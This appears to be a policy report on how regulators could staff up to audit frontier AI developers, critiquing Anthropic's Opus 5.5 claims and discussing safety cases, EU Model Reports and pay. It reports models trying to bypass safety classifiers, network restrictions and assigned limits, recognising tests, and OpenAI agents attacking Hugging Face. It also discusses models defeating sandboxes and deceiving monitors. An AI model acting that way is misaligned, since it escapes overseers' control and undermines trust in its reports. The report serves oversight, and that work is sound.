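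To check the claim, a supervisor first has to know what Anthropic measured. Suppose a developer's research output is 2.5 times what it was two years ago (the numbers are invented), but the company has also hired many more people. If the new staff would have raised output by a factor of 1.5 without AI, AI accounts for a factor of 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If they would have raised it by a factor of only 1.2, AI accounts for about 2.1, which is above it. The records are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

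"Sustained" also needs a definition, since one very productive month presumably wouldn't count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. As with the revised threshold for biological weapons, a supervisor should ask for the old and new versions and apply each to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also writes that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. One external tester, METR, examined whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR (2026) was not paid. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR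 wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

This is useful evidence about what the model can do, and METR is as well qualified as anyone to produce it. It is weaker evidence about the pace of work inside Anthropic. Five tasks in ten days can't establish that pace, because it also depends on how staff use the model and what slows them down.

In his commentary on the Opus 5 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning models now score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company was relying on its impressions instead. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so the same tests would reveal even less about it. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, but with the tests saturated it depends more on internal measures, the evidence that outsiders find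 hardest to examine.

### Is the risk of misalignment low?

A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. In the same system card, Anthropic says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in its August Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and occasionally publishes a Risk Report that covers all its models. The card is meant to explain what the new model changes, so a reader needs both documents.

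In July, Anthropic had rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low". The two phrases may not measure quite the same thing, but a supervisor should ask what changed between July and August, just as a content supervisor would if a platform quietly moved a risk from one level to the next.

Anthropic's Risk Report supports the rating with eight numbered claims. These include the claims that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both hidden and present everywhere in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for the last claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each reason makes such misalignment only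 "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

They might share the assumption that the models behave normally when tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. In November 2026, METR published work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

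For Opus 5.5, the main new evidence was an automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit. Including impossible tasks is sensible, because much of the discussion before the attack on Hugging Face came from agents with such tasks.

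In another test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). An 85% drop could mean a fall from 200 attempts in 1,000 runs to 30, or from 20 to three, so the auditor needs the counts. Anthropic said that every attempt was low in severity and that the model reported each one itself. This covers only the attempts Anthropic found, and any that the model didn't report would be harder to find. Anthropic also acknowledged that current tests can't identify every potential failure.

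Anthropic reported that when staff used Opus 5 before its release, the model tried to get around a safety classifier or a network restriction or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If Anthropic had monitored 50 million completions (an invented figure), that could mean nearly 5,000 attempts. For Opus 5.5, an auditor could ask for the equivalent count, the share of internal use that Anthropic monitored, and the date when staff first got the model. The Risk Report has a section on the review Anthropic carries out before internal use, so the auditor could also check that the review took place before that date.

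Anthropic ran some of its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Without them, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. Customers don't get the model in that state, though a content auditor might still see the result as a failure. The result mostly shows how much protection depends on the safeguards, which Anthropic would then have to keep running everywhere it offers the model.

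METR's work on Opus 5.5 doesn't support the misalignment rating, because METR did not assess the model's alignment. Outsiders have examined parts of the argument at other times. For example, METR lists a March 2026 exercise in which it red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. That result may be out of date if the systems have changed since.

The table sorts some of Anthropic's statements about Opus 5.5 by who outside the company could check them. The classification is this report's own.

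| Statement | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| METR had access to the model before its release | A trained auditor | Compare the agreement with the access logs |
| Some agent tests ran without the production safeguards | A trained auditor | Look up the settings for each test |
| It tried to cross its limits about 85% less often | A machine-learning researcher | Repeat the test and read the transcripts |
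| Its AI research ability is at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 | A machine-learning researcher | Give both models new tasks, with equal effort on elicitation |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace | Nobody | Researchers with internal data could check the measurements, but not what would have happened without AI |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Nobody | Researchers could test parts of the argument, but no experiment gives the overall probability |

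A supervisor can still challenge the last two statements by asking what evidence would have led Anthropic to conclude the opposite. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* similarly recommends that outsiders examine a developer's internal incidents, whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. OpenAI couldn't rule out such suppression after its later training of o3.

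### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where accidents kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system card reports what a developer tested, while a safety case has to connect each result to a conclusion about safety, which makes missing steps in the argument easier to see.

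In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suggested extending the idea to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

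A much simplified case for one training run might consist of three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt an escape, the sandbox would stop it if it did, and a monitor would catch it if the sandbox failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model attempts an escape in one run in 1,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per run.

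That calculation treats the failures as independent. But a model skilled enough to break out of the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the risk is one in 200,000. If the model is also much better at hacking than the testers realised, and defeats the sandbox one time in five, the risk is one in 10,000. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on what could make several safeguards fail together than on the failure rate of any one of them.

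The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the practices OpenAI wants such cases to cover. Developers should:

- clean up training tasks and penalise reward hacking;
- track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning;
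- have models attack the sandbox to find weaknesses;
- keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit;
- monitor agents live, with alerts that call someone and pause the run automatically.

An auditor could check several of these without knowing much about AI, for example by trying to change a stored transcript, or by triggering a test alert at 3 a.m. and timing how long the run takes to stop. Only a researcher could tell whether the clean-up had removed the reward hacks, or whether the monitor detects a subtle attack. The guidelines don't extend past reinforcement learning to deployment, so a model could satisfy them and still need a separate safety case before employees use it. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process, and a supervisor should ask to see a completed one.

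METR published a smaller example in September, in which Haskins and colleagues set out the claims that would have to be true for a monitor that blocks an agent's dangerous actions to be effective. They gave the evidence for each claim and listed the remaining gaps, so a reader who disagrees can point to the exact claim they dispute.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open", and the independent adviser had still approved the work. An AI developer with a launch date also has a reason to assume from the start that its model is safe. A reviewer can look for this by checking whether a safety case has ever delayed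 or changed anything.

### The EU Model Report

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office a Model Report, which is close to a safety case, by the time they put a model on the EU market. They can have a short extension if they send an interim report. In the Model Report, they describe how they trained the model and how people use it, including any use in developing other models. They also explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, what conditions would invalidate their reasoning, and how they decided to go ahead.

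The developer also includes its test results and any reports by outside evaluators, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A researcher can spot a badly designed test from five samples but can't conclude from them that faults are rare. If all five look fine, up to 45% of the others could still contain a fault, by the same calculation as for ten failed runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so for important tests.

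The AI Office can therefore see evidence that readers of a system card can't. Models that a company uses only internally are less certain to be covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI complies with the EU and Californian rules, applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that come from getting around oversight. OpenAI's internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a supervisor should ask how OpenAI decides when the framework applies to internal models.

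### Which skills carry over

The procedures for auditing moderation apply fully to auditing AI models. After a briefing on versions, snapshots and safeguards, someone who has audited moderation could establish which model the developer tested, when staff first used it, whether the monitoring ran and who approved the launch. They could also sample transcripts properly, calculate the confidence interval and notice that a threshold or a rating had changed. Staff who have only read audits by outside firms would need practice first. Under the DSA, those firms do much of the auditing, so they have much of the experience.

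Experience auditing moderation doesn't teach someone to read technical evidence about a model. That work includes recognising that grading rules reward cheating, seeing from an agent's transcript that the testers gave it too little time, and judging whether four reasons for thinking a model safe are independent. These tasks are unlike judging a post against a written rule, and they usually require experience of training or testing models. The auditor and the researcher also need to work on the same case. A researcher working alone might spend a week on excellent transcripts without checking that they came from the released model. An auditor could catch that mistake, but might also confirm every date and setting in a test without noticing that it measured the wrong thing.

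## Hiring, borrowing or buying the missing skills

An agency that can't interpret a training record or judge an answer about virology can retrain its staff, recruit specialists, borrow them from an institute such as AISI, or rely on outside auditors. Most agencies will need a combination that depends on the skills they already have. One department of the European Commission has had to think about this in detail because it recruits for both trust-and-safety work and frontier AI evaluation.

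### Two recruitment calls from one department

The European Commission's department DG CONNECT enforces both the DSA and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025) advertised about 60 posts in April 2025. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 posts in July 2026 for 2027, subject to the budget. The table compares the technical skills in the two calls.

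| Technical skill | DSA enforcement, 2025 | AI Office, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Data science and AI, including "AI model testing and evaluation" | Language models, AI agents, large-scale training |
| Software | Complex applications, secure data systems, cloud infrastructure | Complex AI systems, or general software engineering with a clear interest in AI |
| Effects on society | Sociotechnical specialists who run experiments | Sociotechnical specialists who run experiments and surveys |
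| Project management | Technical project managers | Technical project managers |
| Security | Networks, mobile and web apps, reverse engineering | Protection of model weights, AI-enabled cyber threats, offensive capability |
| Digital forensics | Recovering and preserving evidence from platforms' systems | Not listed |
| Counting users | Measuring traffic to websites and apps | Not listed |
| Auditing | Listed as a policy job, not a technical one | Auditing AI systems and models |
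| AI safety | Not listed | Evaluations, red-teaming, alignment, interpretability (how a model works inside) |
| Severe risks | Not listed | Loss of control, cyber, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| AI infrastructure | Not listed | Chips, training systems, hardware supply |
| Forecasting | Not listed | Trends in AI capability and adoption |

The software, sociotechnical and project-management jobs are nearly the same. Someone who has run experiments on a platform's recommendations could plausibly move to the AI Office without much retraining. The DSA call also lists assessing generative AI as one way technologists might use their skills, so some of the people recruited through it may already know how to test a model.

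The similar wording may exaggerate the overlap, though. The AI Office call refers in one place to people interested in working for the Platforms Directorate, the part of DG CONNECT that enforces the DSA. Whoever wrote it probably started from an older call, so the jobs may share titles because of copying rather than similar work.

The differences are more informative because someone had to add them. The DSA call doesn't list knowledge of weapons, loss of control or AI hardware. It does list traffic measurement, because the law's strictest duties depend on how many users a service has. The AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Checking a company's figure for this requires someone who understands chips and data centres.

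The DSA call allowed at most ten recruits for each graduate-level profile, so at most ten of the 60 could be technologists, and up to ten more could be traffic specialists. The AI Office call doesn't specify how many of its 40 posts are for technologists.

The AI Office treats experience of regulatory supervision as an asset for technologists but does not require it. It lists market surveillance, competition, data protection and cybersecurity as examples, and does not mention online content. Lawyers must have worked for two or three years, depending on their degree, in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on work on compliance, audits or investigations. A lawyer who has worked on DSA cases could meet that condition, but the AI Office also requires knowledge of the legal problems that AI raises.

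All this shows what the department wanted. It doesn't show whom the department hired or how well they did the job.

### Who works where

| Body | Staff | Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, all sectors | 1,676 full-time equivalents | 31 March 2026 | More than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI (June 2025) |
| Ofcom's Online Safety Group | 283 | 30 November 2025 | Not published |
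| EU AI Office | More than 125 | About September 2025 | 27 technology specialists recruited in two rounds in 2024 |
| AISI | About 250 | August 2025 | About 90 |

Ofcom's figures are the most recent but the hardest to interpret. *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (Ofcom, 2026) gives the total number of staff for all its work, including telecoms, broadcasting and post. *Freedom of Information request* (Ofcom, 2025) counts only people assigned to the Online Safety Group. *Internet* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament two days after the date of that count, puts the number in the online safety directorate at about 550.

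The larger figure probably includes people elsewhere in Ofcom. In an earlier ministerial answer, *Ofcom*, Clark (2025) explained that staff in the legal, enforcement and research groups also work on online safety. Clark reported that the Online Safety Group had 189 posts in 2023/24, so it grew by roughly half in about two years.

Ofcom (2025) said that many of its technology experts had built AI tools. According to Ofcom, its staff have also tested how easily people can remove common watermarks from images. But much of the technical work is advisory. Ofcom's job advertisement for a *Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor* describes someone who explains machine learning to the policy, supervision and enforcement teams and tells them whether a proposed rule is technically feasible. That person would help Ofcom ask better questions but couldn't test a frontier model alone.

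The figures for the AI Office and AISI come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Both bodies have advertised more jobs since then, so their current totals are probably higher. The article names hires to the AI Office's safety unit from Oxford, Google and AISI, and hires to AISI from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None came from a content regulator, though journalists tend to name the best-known hires. AISI's chemical and biological team also includes behavioural scientists, policy specialists and generalists.

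### The price of a ten-person team

The AI Security Institute publishes its pay bands, which a regulator can use to estimate the cost of an evaluation team. Pay is a base salary plus a technical allowance, which makes up 40 to 50% of the total at the levels used here. The institute also makes a 28.97% pension contribution, but only on the base salary.

Suppose the regulator wants two people at level 6 to lead the work, four at level 5 and four at level 4, all in the middle of their pay band.

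| Level | People | Pay per person | Of which base salary | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | £130,000 | £74,605 | £260,000 | £43,000 |
| 5 | 4 | £110,000 | £61,620 | £440,000 | £71,000 |
| 4 | 4 | £90,000 | £47,355 | £360,000 | £55,000 |
| All | 10 | | | £1,060,000 | £170,000 |

The team would cost about £1.23 million a year before employer's National Insurance. At 15% of each person's pay above £5,000, that would add about £150,000, bringing the total to about £1.38 million.

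Ofcom spent £88.8 million on online safety in 2025/26, so a team like this would add less than 2% to that. Ofcom's pay scale could be a bigger obstacle. Three quarters of its staff earned less than £79,000 in salary and allowances that year, while AISI's level 4 starts at £85,000. A regulator that matched AISI's salaries would pay its least senior evaluators more than many of the experienced supervisors working beside them.

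Computing and test development cost extra, and the amounts vary enormously. METR assumed in its 2024 protocol that one evaluation would cost a few million dollars, more than this team's annual pay. Running a model on AISI's Zero Energy range was cheap, but building the range took five months.

Ten people also can't cover every risk well. The regulator might hire three software engineers, two machine-learning researchers, two security specialists, a biologist, a chemist and a project manager. Nobody else on that team could check the biologist's judgement. If the biologist left and it took nine months to recruit and vet a replacement, the team would have no biological expertise in the meantime.

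### What else a regulator needs

Money is only one of the resources a regulator needs. In *Regulatory capacity capture*, Neudert (2023) examined why the British government found it so hard to regulate online platforms. Between March and December 2021, she held 33 interviews with 19 people from government and regulators, ten from civil society, universities and similar organisations, and five from the platforms.

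Neudert analysed the interviews in terms of four resources: information, authority, "treasure" (money) and organised expertise (professional staff with relevant knowledge). She concluded that the government lacked much of what it needed and that the platforms were better supplied. Officials often had to ask the platforms for the facts they needed to write new rules, and had little means of checking the answers. Two interviewees reported that platform staff had given policymakers conflicting information to suit what each policymaker wanted.

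She warns that this dependence can lead to capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. Officials who rely on a company for information can pick up its view of the problem, even without bribery or bad faith.

Her figures on money are weaker evidence, as she partly acknowledges. The government set aside more than £110 million for the Online Safety Bill in 2021, while Meta reportedly spent $13 billion on trust and safety between 2016 and 2021. But Meta has to pay for moderating the posts, while the regulator only has to check how well Meta does it.

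Her most relevant finding for staffing is that some interviewees thought the state already had enough expertise, citing Ofcom's background in content regulation. They didn't mention whether this expertise would transfer to online platforms. A minister who now cites Ofcom's experience with platforms as preparation for frontier AI would be extending the same argument to another field.

The study records what people believed in 2021, before the Online Safety Act passed, and covers policymaking rather than enforcement. Ofcom has since gained the power to demand information and impose fines, and has hired many more people. But Parliament can grant powers much faster than a regulator can build expertise, and Britain's evaluators work at AISI rather than at Ofcom, which holds the powers.

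### Retraining the existing staff

Retraining staff is probably the quickest way for a regulator to ask better questions. Ofcom's staff cost an average of about £92,000 a year each in 2025/26, including pensions and National Insurance. If ten supervisors spent three months learning how developers train and test models, their time would cost about £230,000. They could practise on published system cards and sit with evaluators while they read transcripts.

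After that, the supervisors should be able to question a developer's tests, but they still couldn't judge a virology answer or work out why an agent had failed. The agency also has to choose a course that teaches staff to evaluate AI, which they won't learn by using a chatbot to summarise consultation responses. Ofcom says it has improved its AI training, but mentions this alongside trials of AI in its own work, so the training may be about using AI rather than evaluating it.

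The main danger is that staff will overestimate what they have learned. A public affairs employee at a platform told Neudert that they worried less about ignorance than about "the people who think they do understand it." The warning is reasonable, even though the speaker's employer might well have preferred a less confident regulator. A supervisor with three months' training may recognise every term in a safety case but miss the assumption the case depends on. One precaution is to give trainees old evaluations with known faults and see which ones they find.

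Retrained staff may also leave. Four of Neudert's five industry interviewees had previously worked for the British government. All five worked in lobbying or public affairs, where former officials are especially useful, so the figure is weak evidence about technical staff. But an AI developer would have good reason to hire someone who knows how its regulator thinks.

### Recruiting specialists

Recruitment can bring in skills that retraining can't, but public bodies have to compete for them. Transformer reported lightly taxed AI Office salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Regulators won't match that, but they may not have to, because some people want to do public work. A senior Ofcom employee told Neudert that technical staff had once needed an "altruistic approach" to join the public sector,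 but could now get a proper salary.

Other obstacles have little to do with pay. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring process took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that European AI experts often moved to the United States or chose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, so public bodies were also competing with one another for staff.

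An agency also needs someone who can judge the applicants. For its role in biological models, AISI sets a take-home exercise, and one of its specialists discusses the answers with the candidate. Applicants to the Commission may have to take computer-based multiple-choice tests and attend an interview. A well-designed interview could reveal the same things as AISI's exercise, but only if an interviewer knew the subject. An agency making its first technical hire could ask AISI or a university to help assess the candidates.

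While the Commission was setting up the AI Office, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged it to look outside its own staff for a lead scientific adviser. They expected the office to struggle to attract good scientists without a well-qualified leader, which is a strong argument for filling the senior post first. Around September 2025, according to Transformer, the office still had neither that adviser nor a head for its safety unit. It had nevertheless attracted several strong researchers, so a vacancy at the top doesn't make recruitment impossible.

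Fixed-term contracts can cause a team to lose expertise later. Both Commission calls offer one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. An evaluator who joins in 2027 and stays the full six years will leave in 2033, taking any undocumented knowledge with them. If a third of a team started in the same year, they could all reach the limit together.

### Borrowing from an institute

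The Commission's DSA team already works closely with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose researchers examine platforms' recommendation and moderation systems. The centre belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the DSA call describes it as fully integrated in the enforcement team. Some of the DSA's technical recruits could also work at the centre's sites in Seville, Spain, or Ispra, Italy, whereas the AI Office's new posts are all in Brussels.

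In Britain, Ofcom has already worked with AISI on its cyber advice to telecoms companies, and the two could also exchange staff. Ofcom had 12 employees on secondment to other organisations during 2025/26, and AISI accepts secondees. A supervisor who spent six months with AISI's evaluators would learn the field's language without depending on a developer to teach it.

Borrowing staff is cheap, but AISI decides how much help it can spare. If three developers release models in the same month, it will probably test those before it helps Ofcom with an investigation. A written agreement could reserve a number of staff days each year, though these are least likely to be available in an emergency, when everybody needs the same people.

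Another difficulty is that companies that voluntarily share unreleased models with AISI may stop if a bad result could lead to a fine. AISI could keep those tests confidential and run separate ones for the regulator, but then it would do some of the work twice. Evidence for enforcement must also stand up to challenge. A company facing a penalty will want to see the tests and transcripts, but AISI withholds some of its results because they are too sensitive.

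The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can demand the access they need, so they don't depend on the developer's goodwill. But the Commission still needs enough expertise to choose the experts and tell them what to test.

### Relying on outside auditors

Outside auditors suit narrow or temporary needs. Ofcom spent £2.3 million on consultancy in 2025/26, about 1% of its total expenditure. Its policy is to use consultants for specific advice that its staff can't give, and to recruit permanently if it expects to need the skill for longer. By that rule, a regulator responsible for frontier models should employ at least some evaluators, because developers will keep releasing models. It could still hire a specialist for one case, such as an expert in plant disease.

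The EU's Code of Practice is fairly specific about who is qualified to evaluate a model. The developer's evaluation teams have to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. As signs of suitable expertise, the Code lists:

- a doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed a published or widely used evaluation method for the risk;
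- three years' work in a field directly relevant to the risk.

Someone who has investigated influence campaigns for three years might therefore qualify to help test a model for harmful manipulation, one of the risks the Code names. The same experience wouldn't count towards testing for biological weapons. These are only indications, so a regulator should still ask what each team member did.

Developers that follow the Code also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. They don't need them if the model is similarly safe, under the Code's definition, to one already on the market, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage can excuse a developer from having an outside check. A supervisor should ask whom the developer approached and on what terms, because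 suitable evaluators might have turned down an offer of, say, two weeks' access and no right to publish.

American states have also turned to outside checks, with Illinois favouring audits of developers and California a register of auditors. Requiring audits creates demand for auditors but doesn't train any. A register makes auditors easier to find, but a regulator would want to know what they had to prove before joining it, since someone who is very good at checking a hiring algorithm for bias may not know how to read a cyber-range transcript.

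In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run as it happens and talk to the people responsible. By contrast, METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators who work inside the company will also find it harder to stay independent. They will eat lunch with the people whose work they examine, and may hope to be hired there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits their time at any one plant to seven years to protect their objectivity. Those inspectors are also government employees, whereas the developers have promised only third-party evaluators. A useful agreement would specify who chooses and can dismiss the evaluators,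 which systems they can access, what they can publish and whether they can go directly to a regulator.

A regulator needs its own experts even when the outside evaluators are excellent. If an auditor reports that a model failed a dangerous task ten times out of ten, someone at the regulator has to know how little that proves, and to notice if the auditor tested the wrong thing. Without that expertise, the regulator can only check that the report arrived on time and covers each heading. Two or three experienced evaluators on staff might be enough if the outside work is good.

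### One regulator or separate bodies?

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concerned about severe risks to human rights, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Much of the argument for a single regulator is unrelated to staffing. For example, people harmed by an AI system would know where to complain. But the choice between one regulator and several also affects whether an agency can find and keep the skills it needs.

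The best staffing argument for a single body is that it would pool scarce specialists. If Britain could attract six people able to judge biological risk and split them evenly across three agencies, they would work in pairs, and one resignation would leave someone without a colleague to check their judgement. In one body, all six could review one another's work and cover for absences. A single employer would also stop public bodies from bidding against each other for the same people.

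Some cases also need an auditor and a biologist to work together, for example to establish which safeguards a chatbot had and whether its answer to a would-be attacker would have worked. If the two work for separate organizations, they may first need an agreement on sharing confidential information.

Yet people in one organisation don't automatically share their skills, as the gap between Ofcom's telecoms-security and online safety staff suggests. Ofcom also recently absorbed the Phone-paid Services Authority, which regulated premium-rate phone services, and expects the merger to save £6.7 million over five years. The savings are a reasonable argument for merging, but they don't show that staff at either regulator learned the other's work.

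Separate bodies may find it easier to attract researchers. AISI has its own pay arrangements, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models and aren't part of a regulator. In a large regulator, complaints about fake nude pictures might arrive every day with legal deadlines, and managers would be tempted to move engineers from slow research to urgent cases. Even if each decision was sensible, the agency could find after a year that it had built no new tests.

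Petropoulos and Reddel raised a different objection to combining functions, questioning whether the AI Office should promote innovation, research safety and enforce rules all at once when these aims can conflict. This concerns the agency's purpose more than its skills, but it could affect recruitment. A safety researcher may not want to work for a body that also helps the industry grow, and a developer may be less open with researchers whose colleagues can fine it.

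The Commission has taken a middle course by putting two enforcement teams in one department. They can share project managers, software engineers and legal procedures, but each recruits its own specialists. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a looser arrangement. Ofcom and the regulators for competition, data protection and financial services use it to pool some expertise while remaining independent.

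On skills alone, the case for a single national testing team is stronger than the case for a single regulator. Few countries could staff two good biological evaluation teams, but several regulators can use the same test results if they have legal access to them. Each regulator would still need a few people who know enough to request the right test and challenge the results. The testing team would need guaranteed time for research and a right to access models without the developer's consent. Merging Ofcom and AISI might provide both, but so could a short Act of Parliament that kept them separate.
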